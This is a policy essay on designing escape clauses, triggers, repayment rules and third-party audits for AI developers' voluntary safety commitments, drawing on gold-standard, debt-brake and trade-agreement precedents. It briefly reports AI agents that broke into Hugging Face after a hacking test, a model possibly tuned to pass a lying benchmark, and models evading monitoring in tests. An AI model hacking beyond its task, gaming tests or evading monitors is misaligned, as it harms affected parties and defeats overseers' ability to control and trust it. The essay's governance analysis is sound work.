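Disclosure lets outsiders see a developer's reasons for changing a promise, but the developer still picks those reasons after it knows what change it wants. It could instead publish the acceptable grounds along with the promise. Outsiders would then only have to check whether one of them had arisen.

### Four conditions for a useful ground

A developer should state the grounds for revising a commitment in advance. Each ground should be something that the developer can't bring about and that other people can observe. It should permit only a limited, temporary departure from the original commitment, with a set procedure for returning to it.

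A developer that wants to cut safety work can nearly always find a true fact that seems to support the cut. In most years its models will do better than expected on some test, a rival will release something, and a line of research will disappoint. If the developer has to name its grounds for revision beforehand, it can't choose among these facts afterwards.

Outsiders also need to be able to check whether the ground for a revision has been met. If a developer may cut safety work "if it judges the danger to be lower", the decision depends only on its own opinion. A long queue at an outside testing centre is a better ground, because the centre can publish the queue's length.

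But an observable event is a poor ground for revision if the developer controls it. For example, anyone could verify that a developer's testing facility was full, but the developer might have kept it full by refusing to build a second one. It could then use the full facility as an excuse to revise its commitment whenever capabilities work became more tempting.

Limits on the size and length of an exception stop a brief emergency from excusing a permanent cut to the commitment, and they give outsiders a date to review it. If the reason for the exception is permanent, such as when a danger turns out never to have existed, the developer should openly replace the commitment instead of extending the exception year after year.

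### Wartime gold and German debt

Before 1914, the leading countries promised to exchange their currencies for gold at a fixed price. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland (1995) argue in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* that these countries understood the promise to have an exception. In a major war, a government could suspend the exchange and print money to pay its army, provided that it later returned to the old price.

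Britain suspended its promise to redeem notes in gold in 1797, during its war with revolutionary France, and resumed payment at the old price in 1821. The United States suspended during the Civil War and resumed in 1879. Both countries went through long periods of falling prices in order to resume. Bordo and Kydland stress that the rule was simple and had few exceptions, so a government could not easily pass off ordinary inflation as an emergency. Everyone could see whether there was a war, and hardly any government would start one just to escape the promise.

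The exception rested largely on custom, which developers don't have, so they would need to write theirs down. It was also only loosely temporary, since the United States took almost fourteen years after the Civil War to resume gold payments. Returning to a fixed price probably mattered more than returning quickly, because anyone could compare the market price of gold with the old official price and see how far the currency still had to rise. In 1875 Congress set 1 January 1879 as the date for resumption, and paper dollars reached their full value in gold shortly before then.

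A promise to return to gold at the old price is of little use if the government can't afford to keep it, and the First World War made keeping it much harder. Britain returned at its pre-war price in 1925 but had to give it up in 1931, and France returned at about a fifth of the franc's pre-war value.

Germany has tried both a vague exception and a narrow one. Its old constitutional rule limited new federal borrowing to the amount budgeted for investment, except to avert a disturbance of the "macroeconomic equilibrium". Almost any year of slow growth or high unemployment could count as such a disturbance, and the rule didn't require a repayment plan. The government relied on the exception for its 2004 budget, and the Federal Constitutional Court let that budget stand in 2007.

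Germany adopted a stricter rule in 2009 and first applied it in 2011. It limits federal borrowing, adjusted for the business cycle, to 0.35% of annual output. Parliament can exceed the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is beyond the state's control and seriously harms its finances. A majority of all members must approve both the exception and a repayment plan.

Parliament didn't use the exception until 2020, then used it four years in a row, citing the pandemic and later the energy crisis. Parliament must approve each use, but the government normally has a majority there, so the court turned out to be the stronger check. In November 2023 it struck down an attempt to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. It found that lawmakers had not adequately explained how the spending would deal with the pandemic, and that they could not save up emergency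 borrowing for later years. It also held that parliament must explain itself more fully the longer ago an emergency began.

Germany has been less strict about returning to its normal borrowing limits. Parliament moved the start of repayment for the first pandemic debts from 2023 to 2028, with the last payments due in 2058. In March 2025 it amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending from the limits and allow a €500 billion infrastructure fund. The amendment needed two-thirds majorities in both chambers, whereas an AI developer's board could rewrite a voluntary promise at a single meeting.

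### Why using the clause should cost something

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that agree to lower their trade barriers without knowing how strongly their own industries will later demand protection. If the agreement has no exception, a government under severe pressure breaks it and cooperation ends. With an exception, the government can raise its barriers for a while, accept a penalty and return to the agreement with its reputation intact. The penalty must be large enough that governments don't use the exception all the time, but small enough that they don't abandon the agreement. Much the same is true of the penalty for breaking a commitment in the theory of central banks.

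In this model the government voluntarily penalises itself in public because it wants others to keep cooperating, and an international body only confirms that it has done so. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that exceptions make agreements easier to reach. By the same reasoning, a developer may be more willing to promise an exact safety share if it knows it has an honest way out.

Real trade rules work roughly like this. Under Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country may protect an industry that imports have seriously injured. It must then compensate the exporters it harms or accept equivalent retaliation. In the United States, a government commission first investigates whether imports caused the injury. Protection can last five years and may be extended for three more.

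But countries also have less burdensome exits. Anti-dumping rules let them tax imports that they say foreign firms are selling below a fair price, and they need not provide compensation. Rosendorff and Milner count 92 American cases under the main exception between 1975 and 1990, of which only 13 led to protection. Countries worldwide had used the anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970. These figures cover different places and periods, and Rosendorff and Milner offer them more as illustration than as a test, but they fit the prediction that governments will use the least burdensome exit most.

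The easiest way for a developer to escape a commitment is to redefine what counts as safety work or rewrite the promise. If using an exception involves an outside review and a penalty, while rewriting the promise requires only a blog post, few developers will use the exception. The promise therefore also needs a rule that makes rewriting it slow.

### The clauses that developers have written

Several AI developers have made parts of their safety frameworks depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company tracks. When OpenAI announced this version, it wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase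 the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at once.

Even so, this is the most carefully drafted clause of its kind. Its trigger, a rival's release, is public and outside OpenAI's control, and OpenAI has promised to disclose any use of the clause. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's system is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable, and it sets no date for restoring its own requirements.

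The limit on added risk is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies to each developer separately. Suppose a careless company's model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 2% to 10%, and each further developer that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each could call its own contribution small, but eight of them would add four points. The promise to stay more protective has a similar weakness, because a developer only has to be more protective than the least careful company.

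The clause may not last in this form. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI has recently shown more restraint than the clause would require. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that it has paused internal training and delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

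Google DeepMind's wording has been looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It didn't say which organisations, how similar or for how long.

Meta's condition is harder to notice because it is part of a definition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta's April 2026 framework places a model in its highest risk category if further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. A model also qualifies if releasing it could "uniquely enable" an attack and Meta can't reduce that risk. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it, so this second criterion may not apply. Meta would not have to announce that it was using an exception. In principle, one of Meta's own earlier releases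 could have the same effect.

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay depend on whether it has a clear lead or whether every comparable competitor can make a strong safety argument. Outsiders can rarely observe either condition. Anthropic also partly controls the size of its lead, because delaying a model reduces that lead.

| Developer | Stated beforehand | Observable by others | Outside its control | Limited, with a way back |
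|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partly: the release is public, but OpenAI judges the risk | Mostly | Limited, but with no end date |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Vaguely | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Meta | Yes, inside a definition | Partly | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Rarely | Partly | The promise applies again if rivals match it, but outsiders may not know when |

### The charge of moving the goalposts

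The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published its Summer 2026 index in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the reviewers as calling these changes "moving the goalposts".

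The finding covers rather different changes. The index says Google DeepMind in effect voided its earlier commitment, but criticises OpenAI for leaving itself room to adjust. The index's appendix notes that OpenAI's framework still calls for halting development at the highest capability level. The summary also says the changes have "undermined safety frameworks across the board", a judgement that one reviewer made about Anthropic's retreat.

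Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. They want a pause commitment to hold whatever competitors do, so they count any clause that makes it depend on competitors as a retreat. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether new evidence justified a particular change. The index is better evidence that the four companies weakened their promises than that they reneged on them.

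Neither Axios nor AFP, whose report NDTV ran as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, includes a reply from any of the four. Both quote Mistral, a French developer that ranked last and objected that the index doesn't suit companies whose models anyone can download and modify. Two of the four had answered the previous edition in December 2025. Google DeepMind told reporters that it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that safety was core to how it builds and deploys AI. Neither statement addresses the charge about pausing, which came seven months later.

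Anthropic and OpenAI have also said they would support an option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute objects that these proposals depend on several companies in several countries stopping together, and leave open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic has since delayed training on its own, but it too was to decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to end the delay.

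### A clause for a 40% pledge

Suppose a developer pledges to devote 40% of its AI research labour to safety. Some of that work must be done at an independent testing centre, where several developers run dangerous experiments securely. The developer might write the following exception for a bottleneck at the centre.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The centre reports that safety experiments waited more than 30 days on average in each of the last two months. |
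| Evidence | The centre publishes its queue records. The developer publishes its safety share for the last four quarters and what it has done to shorten the queue, at least 30 days before any cut. |
| Burden of proof | The developer must show that the trigger has occurred and how much labour the queue has left idle. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the share stays at 40%. |
| Size | The cut may not exceed the idle labour or ten percentage points, whichever is smaller. |
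| Length | The cut lasts at most two quarters. The developer may extend it once, for one quarter, with new evidence. |
| Restoration | The share returns to 40% when the cut ends, without a further decision. The developer then works at 45% until it has repaid one and a half times the share it missed. |
| Exclusions | A rival's release, lost customers and lower revenue are not grounds for a cut. |
| Amendment | Any change that weakens the pledge or this clause takes effect 12 months after publication. |

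Suppose the average wait reaches 45 days in January and 50 in February, leaving 12 percentage points' worth of safety labour idle. The developer publishes its evidence on 1 March and cuts its share from 40% to 30% on 1 April. The cap on cuts is ten points, so it must find other safety work for the remaining two. The share returns to 40% on 1 October, or on 1 January if the developer proves its case again. Because the developer will by then have had months to find other useful safety work, it should have to explain the extension more fully than the original cut, as the German court required for old emergencies.

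Without an extension, the developer falls ten points short of its pledge in each of two quarters, or 20 in total. It owes 30, so it works at 45%, five points above the pledge, for six quarters. The extra ten points are the penalty for using the clause. A developer in a race might still use it if it values labour now at more than one and a half times labour later, but it can do so only when the centre reports a queue, and only up to the cap. Repayment is also useful when the cut is honest, because the delayed experiments still need doing.

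The clause measures the debt in percentage points because AI labour is growing quickly. If the developer had 100 units of AI labour in each of the two quarters, it fell 20 units short in total. If it has 200 units a quarter when it makes up the shortfall, five extra percentage points come to ten units a quarter, or 60 over six quarters. If it owed a fixed 30 units, it could finish in three quarters at that rate, when labour was plentiful and each unit mattered less. Governments that returned to the old gold price similarly refused to repay wartime lenders in cheaper money.

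Ruling out competition as a ground for revision is stricter than the clauses developers have written. But those clauses mostly concern safeguards, and a rival's release can make some safeguards pointless. Research into keeping models under control is no less useful when a rival has moved ahead, and it may become more urgent.

The developer could write a similar exception that lets it cut back the work it committed to when risk is lower than forecast. The exception might apply, for example, if an outside laboratory found that the developer's models evade monitoring in fewer than 2% of tests, when the developer had forecast at least 10%. The cut should last only until the next scheduled test. The developer shouldn't have to make up the skipped work, since it no longer needs it.

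### Thresholds that developers can game

A developer that sets a precise threshold knows exactly which result it needs. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several cases found by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' policies. In one, xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule didn't apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. Outsiders can't tell from that score whether xAI made the model more truthful or tuned it to pass the test.

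Vaguer wording leaves room for dispute about what a commitment requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it classed as highly capable at hacking. Critics said its framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, which OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts disagreed, and no independent body could settle the dispute before release.

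Companies do sometimes declare that a model has reached a threshold that requires more safety work. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had met the company's highest threshold for hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards. This is more credible than a finding that no threshold applies, because it made OpenAI's own release harder. A developer judging whether it may cut safety work benefits from deciding that it may, so it should not make that judgement alone.

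The developer could also game the draft clause by sending the centre needless experiments to lengthen the queue. The centre could prevent this by not counting any experiments beyond the developer's average number for the previous year. It could also look more closely at waits of 25 to 35 days, so that the developer gained less from pushing the figure just over the threshold.

### Measures that stop working

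A measure can also become obsolete without anyone gaming it. Suppose a developer counts AI labour by computing time and gives safety research 40 hours out of every 100. An old model does one unit of research an hour and a new one does five. If the developer ran the old model on safety and the new one on capabilities, safety would get 40 units of research and capabilities 300. Safety's share of the work would be about 12%, but the reported figure would still be 40%. The pledge should therefore require the developer to use the same mix of models for both kinds of work.

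Each measure in the clause could expire after a year unless someone outside the company renewed it. If a measure lapsed, the developer would have to keep to 40% until the measure was replaced, so it would gain nothing by letting its tests go out of date. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Companies can argue for changes, but they don't write the standards they are audited against. AI does not yet have a comparable body.

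### A procedure for events nobody listed

No list can cover every legitimate ground for revision. NDTV reports that in June 2026 the US government, citing national security, blocked Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Mythos model, then lifted the ban within weeks. Few people drafting a safety pledge three years earlier would have planned for such an order, and a similar one could leave a developer without the models it needs for its safety research.

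A longer list isn't a good solution. If a developer listed ten independent grounds, each with a 20% chance of arising in a given year, at least one would arise in about 89% of years. The developer should instead list the few events it can describe precisely and agree on a procedure for the rest.

International currency agreements have used such procedures, which make a vague ground for revision much safer because someone other than the party seeking the change decides whether it applies. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates after the Second World War, a country could devalue in a "fundamental disequilibrium". Rosendorff and Milner note that even economists couldn't agree on what that meant. But a country needed approval from the International Monetary Fund for a change of more than about 10%. Germany's old borrowing rule was equally vague, but the government that wanted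 to borrow made the first judgement itself.

A developer that wanted to cut its safety share for an unlisted reason could be required to publish a short case that names the new event, explains why the developer had not foreseen it, and shows that the cut passes the advance-endorsement test. A reviewer whom the developer could not overrule would then have 30 days to decide, and the share would stay at 40% if the reviewer reached no decision. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development, but the Future of Life Institute criticises the company for letting its leaders override its safety advisory group.

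Some events need a response in less than 30 days, so the developer could make a provisional cut of up to five points while the reviewer considered its case. If the reviewer refused, the developer would restore the share at once and contribute double what it had withheld. An approved cut would last one quarter and have to be made up on the same terms as a listed one, so the developer would have no reason to prefer the vaguer route.

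If the same kind of event came up twice, the developer could add it to the list of grounds for revision, with its own trigger and limits. The new ground should apply only from the following year, so that the developer couldn't write it to justify a cut it already wanted to make.

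## Can a third party check the developer's reasons?

A review takes expert time and delays decisions, so a developer shouldn't need one for every change to its safety share. Under the draft clause for a 40% pledge, a reviewer rules only on reasons that weren't listed in advance. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) works out more generally which decisions are worth checking.

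### A minimum with an escape clause

Their model has a principal, such as a company's headquarters, and an agent, such as the manager of one of its divisions. The manager knows better than headquarters how useful an investment would be, but he always wants to spend more than headquarters would in his place. Headquarters can't pay him to hold back, so it limits what he may spend. It can also pay for an audit, which reveals everything he knows. Headquarters announces a rule, and the manager decides whether to ask for an audit. He then picks an amount the rule allows, given the result of any audit.

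Without audits, the best rule under fairly general conditions is a cap on spending, like the inflation cap in Athey and colleagues' work on central banks. If audits are cheap enough and worth using, the best rule is a *threshold with an escape clause*. The manager can spend any amount up to the cap without asking. If he needs much more, he requests an audit and gets the amount headquarters would have chosen if it had known what he knows.

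For an AI developer, the cap again becomes a minimum safety share. The developer can choose any share above the minimum but must seek an audit to go below it. Suppose the minimum is 30%, the developer always wants ten percentage points less than the best share, and the reviewer approves a share under 30% only if the best share is below 20%.

| Best share | Share the developer wants | Does it seek an audit? | Share delivered |
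|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | No | 40% |
| 35% | 25% | No | 30% |
| 25% | 15% | No, because its case is too weak | 30% |
| 10% | 0% | Yes | 10% |

When the best share is 25%, the developer does five percentage points too much safety work. Outsiders accept that error because an audit would cost them more. The developer would still like an audit, because it would show that 25% is enough, so the rule has to penalise weak requests for audits.

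The model also covers a person who limits her own future spending because she expects to be tempted. A voluntary safety promise is similar, because the board that makes it is restricting a future board. The first board therefore has to give the reviewer enough power to hold the later one to the rule.

Auditing every case is never the best rule, however cheap audits are. A reviewer who audits everyone could do better by offering to skip the audit for any developer that delivers the highest share that could be best in any case. Only a developer whose best share is already close to that figure would accept. Because the developer dislikes extra safety work more than outsiders do, and pays no more for the audit than they do, any offer it accepts also leaves outsiders better off.

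In the earlier example, the best share is equally likely to lie anywhere from 20% to 60%. With a temptation of ten points and no audits, the average squared error was 67. If each audit adds 25 to the loss, as much as missing the best share by five points, auditing every case gives an average loss of 25. The average loss falls to about 21 if the reviewer audits only developers whose best share is below 50% and requires 55% from everyone else.

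More expensive audits can change the form of the best rule. Halac and Yared construct examples in which headquarters does better by auditing only middling requests and approving the largest ones without an audit. For a developer, the equivalent rule would require an audit for a cut to 20% but not for a cut to 5%. Developers with ordinary reasons wouldn't take the 5%, because it is much less safety work than they want, and the reviewer would save the cost of auditing the extreme cases. But a developer whose best share is 20% wants 10%, so the unaudited 5% is only five points from its preference. To make an audit equally attractive, the reviewer would have to let it deliver 15%, even after establishing that 20% was best.

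A reviewer would find it hard to stick to such a rule. Halac and Yared therefore consider a principal with limited commitment, who can change what the agent may do after seeing whether he requested an audit and what it found. This principal always assigns the best amount after an audit, so the rule that audits only middling requests no longer works. The best rule is then the threshold with an escape clause, regardless of the cost of an audit, as long as auditing is worthwhile.

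Under limited commitment, the principal can no longer punish weak requests. In the example with an audit cost of 25, the reviewer would audit 94% of cases instead of 75%, even if each audit cost the developer as much as it cost outsiders. Halac and Yared suggest that a principal in this position may want to make audits costly for the agent to discourage unnecessary requests.

### What an audit adds to the earlier example

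In the example used to compare rigid and breakable promises, the best share is 0.40 nine times in ten and 0.10 when there is a bottleneck. The developer always wants 0.10 less than the best share. Suppose it must deliver 0.40 unless an audit, which costs 0.04, confirms the bottleneck and lowers the minimum to 0.10.

In the ordinary case, the developer has nothing to gain from an audit because it would confirm that 0.40 was right. In the rare case, the developer wants zero and would lose 0.16 by delivering 0.40, so it requests the audit and delivers 0.10, which is the best share. The only loss is the cost of the audit, which happens one time in ten, so the average loss is 0.0040. The average loss is 0.0050 when the developer can break its promise for a fixed penalty of 0.04.

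The audit's advantage grows as capabilities work becomes more profitable. At a temptation of 0.25, the developer broke its promise every time under the fixed penalty, and the average loss rose to about 0.097. With a reliable audit, the loss stays at 0.0040 however strong the temptation, because the developer can't get a lower share just by paying for it.

Real reviewers make mistakes. In the table below, a wrong approval lets a developer without a bottleneck deliver any share down to 0.10.

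| Reviewer's mistakes | Who pays for the audit | Temptation | Does the developer ask in the ordinary case? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Developer | 0.10 | No | 0.0040 |
| Refuses 20% of justified requests | Developer | 0.10 | No | 0.0058 |
| Approves 20% of unjustified requests | Developer | 0.10 | No | 0.0040 |
| Approves 20% of unjustified requests | Someone else | 0.10 | Yes | 0.0418 |
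| Approves 80% of unjustified requests | Developer | 0.25 | Yes | 0.0850 |

Wrong approvals do no harm as long as the developer has no incentive to seek them. With a 20% chance of wrongly gaining approval, a request is worth only 0.002 to the developer, far less than the 0.04 it would pay for the audit. If someone else pays, the developer asks every time. Most of the loss then comes from auditing cases that never needed it, and the total exceeds the 0.0100 loss from letting the developer do as it likes. Charging the developer slightly more than 0.0025 for each refused request would remove the incentive, though an honest developer would also have to pay if the reviewer wrongly refused its request.

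The last row is the most worrying. At a temptation of 0.25, the developer will pay for an audit in the ordinary case if it has more than a 64% chance of wrongly getting approval. At 80%, the arrangement does worse than having no promise, which would result in a loss of 0.057. Halac and Yared don't model mistaken audits, but they conjecture that their results would hold if audits were accurate enough. They say very inaccurate audits would be equivalent to burning money.

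### Cap and escape in world trade

Trade agreements already combine free choice with verification. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models agreements in which each government knows how hard its industries are pressing for protection, but other governments don't. A government can set any tariff below an agreed cap, but must verify its circumstances to exceed the cap.

Governments can have an escape clause without using it constantly. They set tariffs below the cap far more often than they use the escape clause to exceed it. Beshkar and Bond found that 54% of the product lines in their data had tariffs below the cap in 2007. Governments had started safeguard investigations, which can permit a temporary tariff above the cap, for only 0.4% of product lines, and adopted a safeguard in about two-fifths of those.

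Their model also predicts that a country with more power over world prices should have a lower cap and use the escape more often, because it gains more from raising its tariffs at other countries' expense. World Trade Organization data fit both predictions. By analogy, a developer under stronger commercial pressure should have a higher minimum safety share and face more audits.

Cheaper verification should also make caps stricter. In the example with best shares from 20% to 60%, the best minimum is 30% without audits. An escape clause raises that to 55% if an audit costs 25 and to 58% if an audit costs 4. Developers that want credit for ambitious promises therefore have a reason to make themselves easy to audit.

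In the trade system, unlike in Halac and Yared's model, a government that wants to exceed its cap conducts the investigation itself, and other countries can then dispute the result. If a developer investigated its own bottleneck, someone would need to be similarly able to dispute its findings, but the people who rely on its promise rarely have the information to do so.

### What the reviewer has to find out

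A reviewer has to establish whether the developer's facts are true and new, and whether they justify the size of the proposed cut. Suppose a developer cuts its safety share from 40% to 30% and says the reason is that its secure testing facility is full.

To check the facts, the reviewer needs the facility's logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with the supposedly idle researchers. If the developer had instead claimed that the danger had fallen, the reviewer would need the model, including a version without its safeguards, and the means to repeat the company's tests.

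The reviewer also has to look at the whole company. If safety work uses 40 of the 100 units of computing power in the research cluster under review, its share appears to be 40%. But if another cluster has 60 units, all used for capabilities work, the company-wide share is 25%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from accurate findings about one part of it.

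To check whether the developer's facts are new, a reviewer needs dated forecasts, board minutes and drafts of earlier budgets, which would show whether the developer expected the facility to fill up when it made the promise. Testing a model can't reveal this. If the developer had published its forecasts at the time, the reviewer would have much less work to do.

The size of the cut is the hardest thing to judge, because no record shows how large it should be. The reviewer needs to see what the developer will do with the freed labour, and has to understand the research well enough to say what else the idle staff could usefully do. If two experts put the justified share at 27% and 33%, the reviewer could put the burden of proof on the developer by approving 33% and asking for more evidence before allowing less.

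Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the first, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system and relies heavily on the company's own statements. The second lasts several months or more and adds interviews with staff in several departments and records of the company's decisions and how it allocates computing power. Reviewing a cut in the safety share requires at least the second level.

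Even then, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues warn that tracking computing power is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take some claims about it on trust. The third level would include continuous monitoring and could uncover most concealment, while the fourth should catch even determined deception. In January 2026 they thought the third level might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

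### Which reviewers could examine a cut

Several arrangements for outside or independent review exist or are forthcoming, but companies and governments designed most of them for other purposes.

| Reviewer | What it mainly examines | Could it examine a cut in the safety share? |
|---|---|---|
| External reviewers under Anthropic's policy | The company's reports on the danger from its models | Only a claim that the danger had fallen |
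| Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's | Whether the company follows its stated practices and commitments | Yes, if they can see budgets and board papers |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety and security decisions | Perhaps, depending on what counts as such a decision |
| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | A developer's compliance, once a year from 2028 | Only if the audit covers the document containing the promise |
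| Auditors under the White House accord | Companies' internal controls | Possibly, but the accord is voluntary |

The outside reviews under Anthropic's policy cover its Risk Reports. METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest level of their scale. Such a reviewer could test a claim that models had become less dangerous, but would need quite different records to test a claim that safety researchers had run out of useful work.

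Embedded evaluators are the most promising third-party check. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it says. They would verify commitments, which could include a promised safety share. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that by December Anthropic was already working with evaluators who had access inside the company.

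Besides having access, an evaluator must be free to report an unjustified cut publicly, and the developer must not be able to end the arrangement in response. A law could guarantee both protections. In November Amodei proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators and tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. Mathur reports that regulators could then block a model if the risk was unacceptable. The tests would cover only models, so the evaluators would still have to examine changes in staffing or computing power.

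In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu calls access for evaluators a good step but says it will have limited effect if Anthropic can't control its models. His objection is fair as a comment on safety, because an evaluator can establish that a company cut its research on control for a bad reason but can't do the missing research.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop the release of a model, which most outside reviewers can't do. It is part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, California and Delaware secured a term that requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. If moving computing power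 from safety to products counts as such a decision, the directors can't do it for the sake of higher profit.

OpenAI hasn't said publicly how it defines those decisions, so outsiders don't know whether the committee could veto a cut. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power over releases. But its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. As of September, Kolter was also the only director of the nonprofit who did not sit on the company's board.

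The committee may also depend on staff to report problems to it. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI employees linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test of hacking skills but advised that stopping it "was not required". In July the agents broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain says it is unknown whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. A slow decline in the safety share would be easier to miss than a hacking incident, so the committee would need regular figures as well as the right to ask questions.

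Anthropic backed Illinois's SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Annual audits under SB 315 might come too late, because a developer could cut its safety share for two quarters after one audit and restore it before the next.

In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor with a broad enough assignment could examine the safety share. But signing is voluntary, and a company could presumably abandon the accord as easily as the promise the auditor was checking. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned, according to InfoCom, that one company going back on its voluntary commitments would be enough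 to put the public at risk.

### Independence, speed, secrecy and expertise

An auditor whom the developer pays and can replace has an incentive to approve too much, and in the numerical example frequent wrong approvals did more harm than having no promise at all. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as a warning about auditors that depend on a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, payment not to depend on the result, and people to observe waiting periods before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors without relying on the audited company.

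Having so few leading developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can threaten the auditor's independence. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and charged each the same, would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit or clients outside frontier AI. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, and so have an interest in a larger market for audits. That doesn't make their proposals wrong, but governments should also get advice from others when deciding who may act as an auditor.

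Speed is a problem because an audit with enough access takes months. If a developer cuts its safety share for two quarters, a six-month audit will finish just as the cut ends. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year, and start further reviews when something important happens. A reviewer who already understood a developer's budgets would then need to investigate only the new claim. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an auditor's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change. Approval of a cut could then end as soon as the testing facility had room again.

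Developers will object to showing outsiders their budgets and unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. An AI auditor could work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, publish only a summary, and give the full report to the board and perhaps a regulator. In the summary, the auditor could state that the safety share fell to 30%, that the facility had been full since February and that the cut was no larger than the idle labour. None of this would reveal how many chips the company owned.

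Secrecy shouldn't help the developer win its case. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Under that rule, a developer that wanted to cut its share but wouldn't show its logs would have to keep the share at 40%.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their second level might cost $1 million or more, which is little for a company of Anthropic's size. Qualified people are harder to find, and many of them own shares in the companies they would examine. The proposed compromise would bar the lead auditor from holding shares directly in the audited company and require others to disclose theirs. Recent employees could work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction.

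That compromise would help in judging the size of a cut to a safety team. A researcher who has just left a shrinking team may know better than anyone whether it still had useful work to do, but also has a reason to say it did. The lead auditor should hear the researcher's evidence, compare it with the logs and budgets, and leave the decision to someone with no stake in the team.
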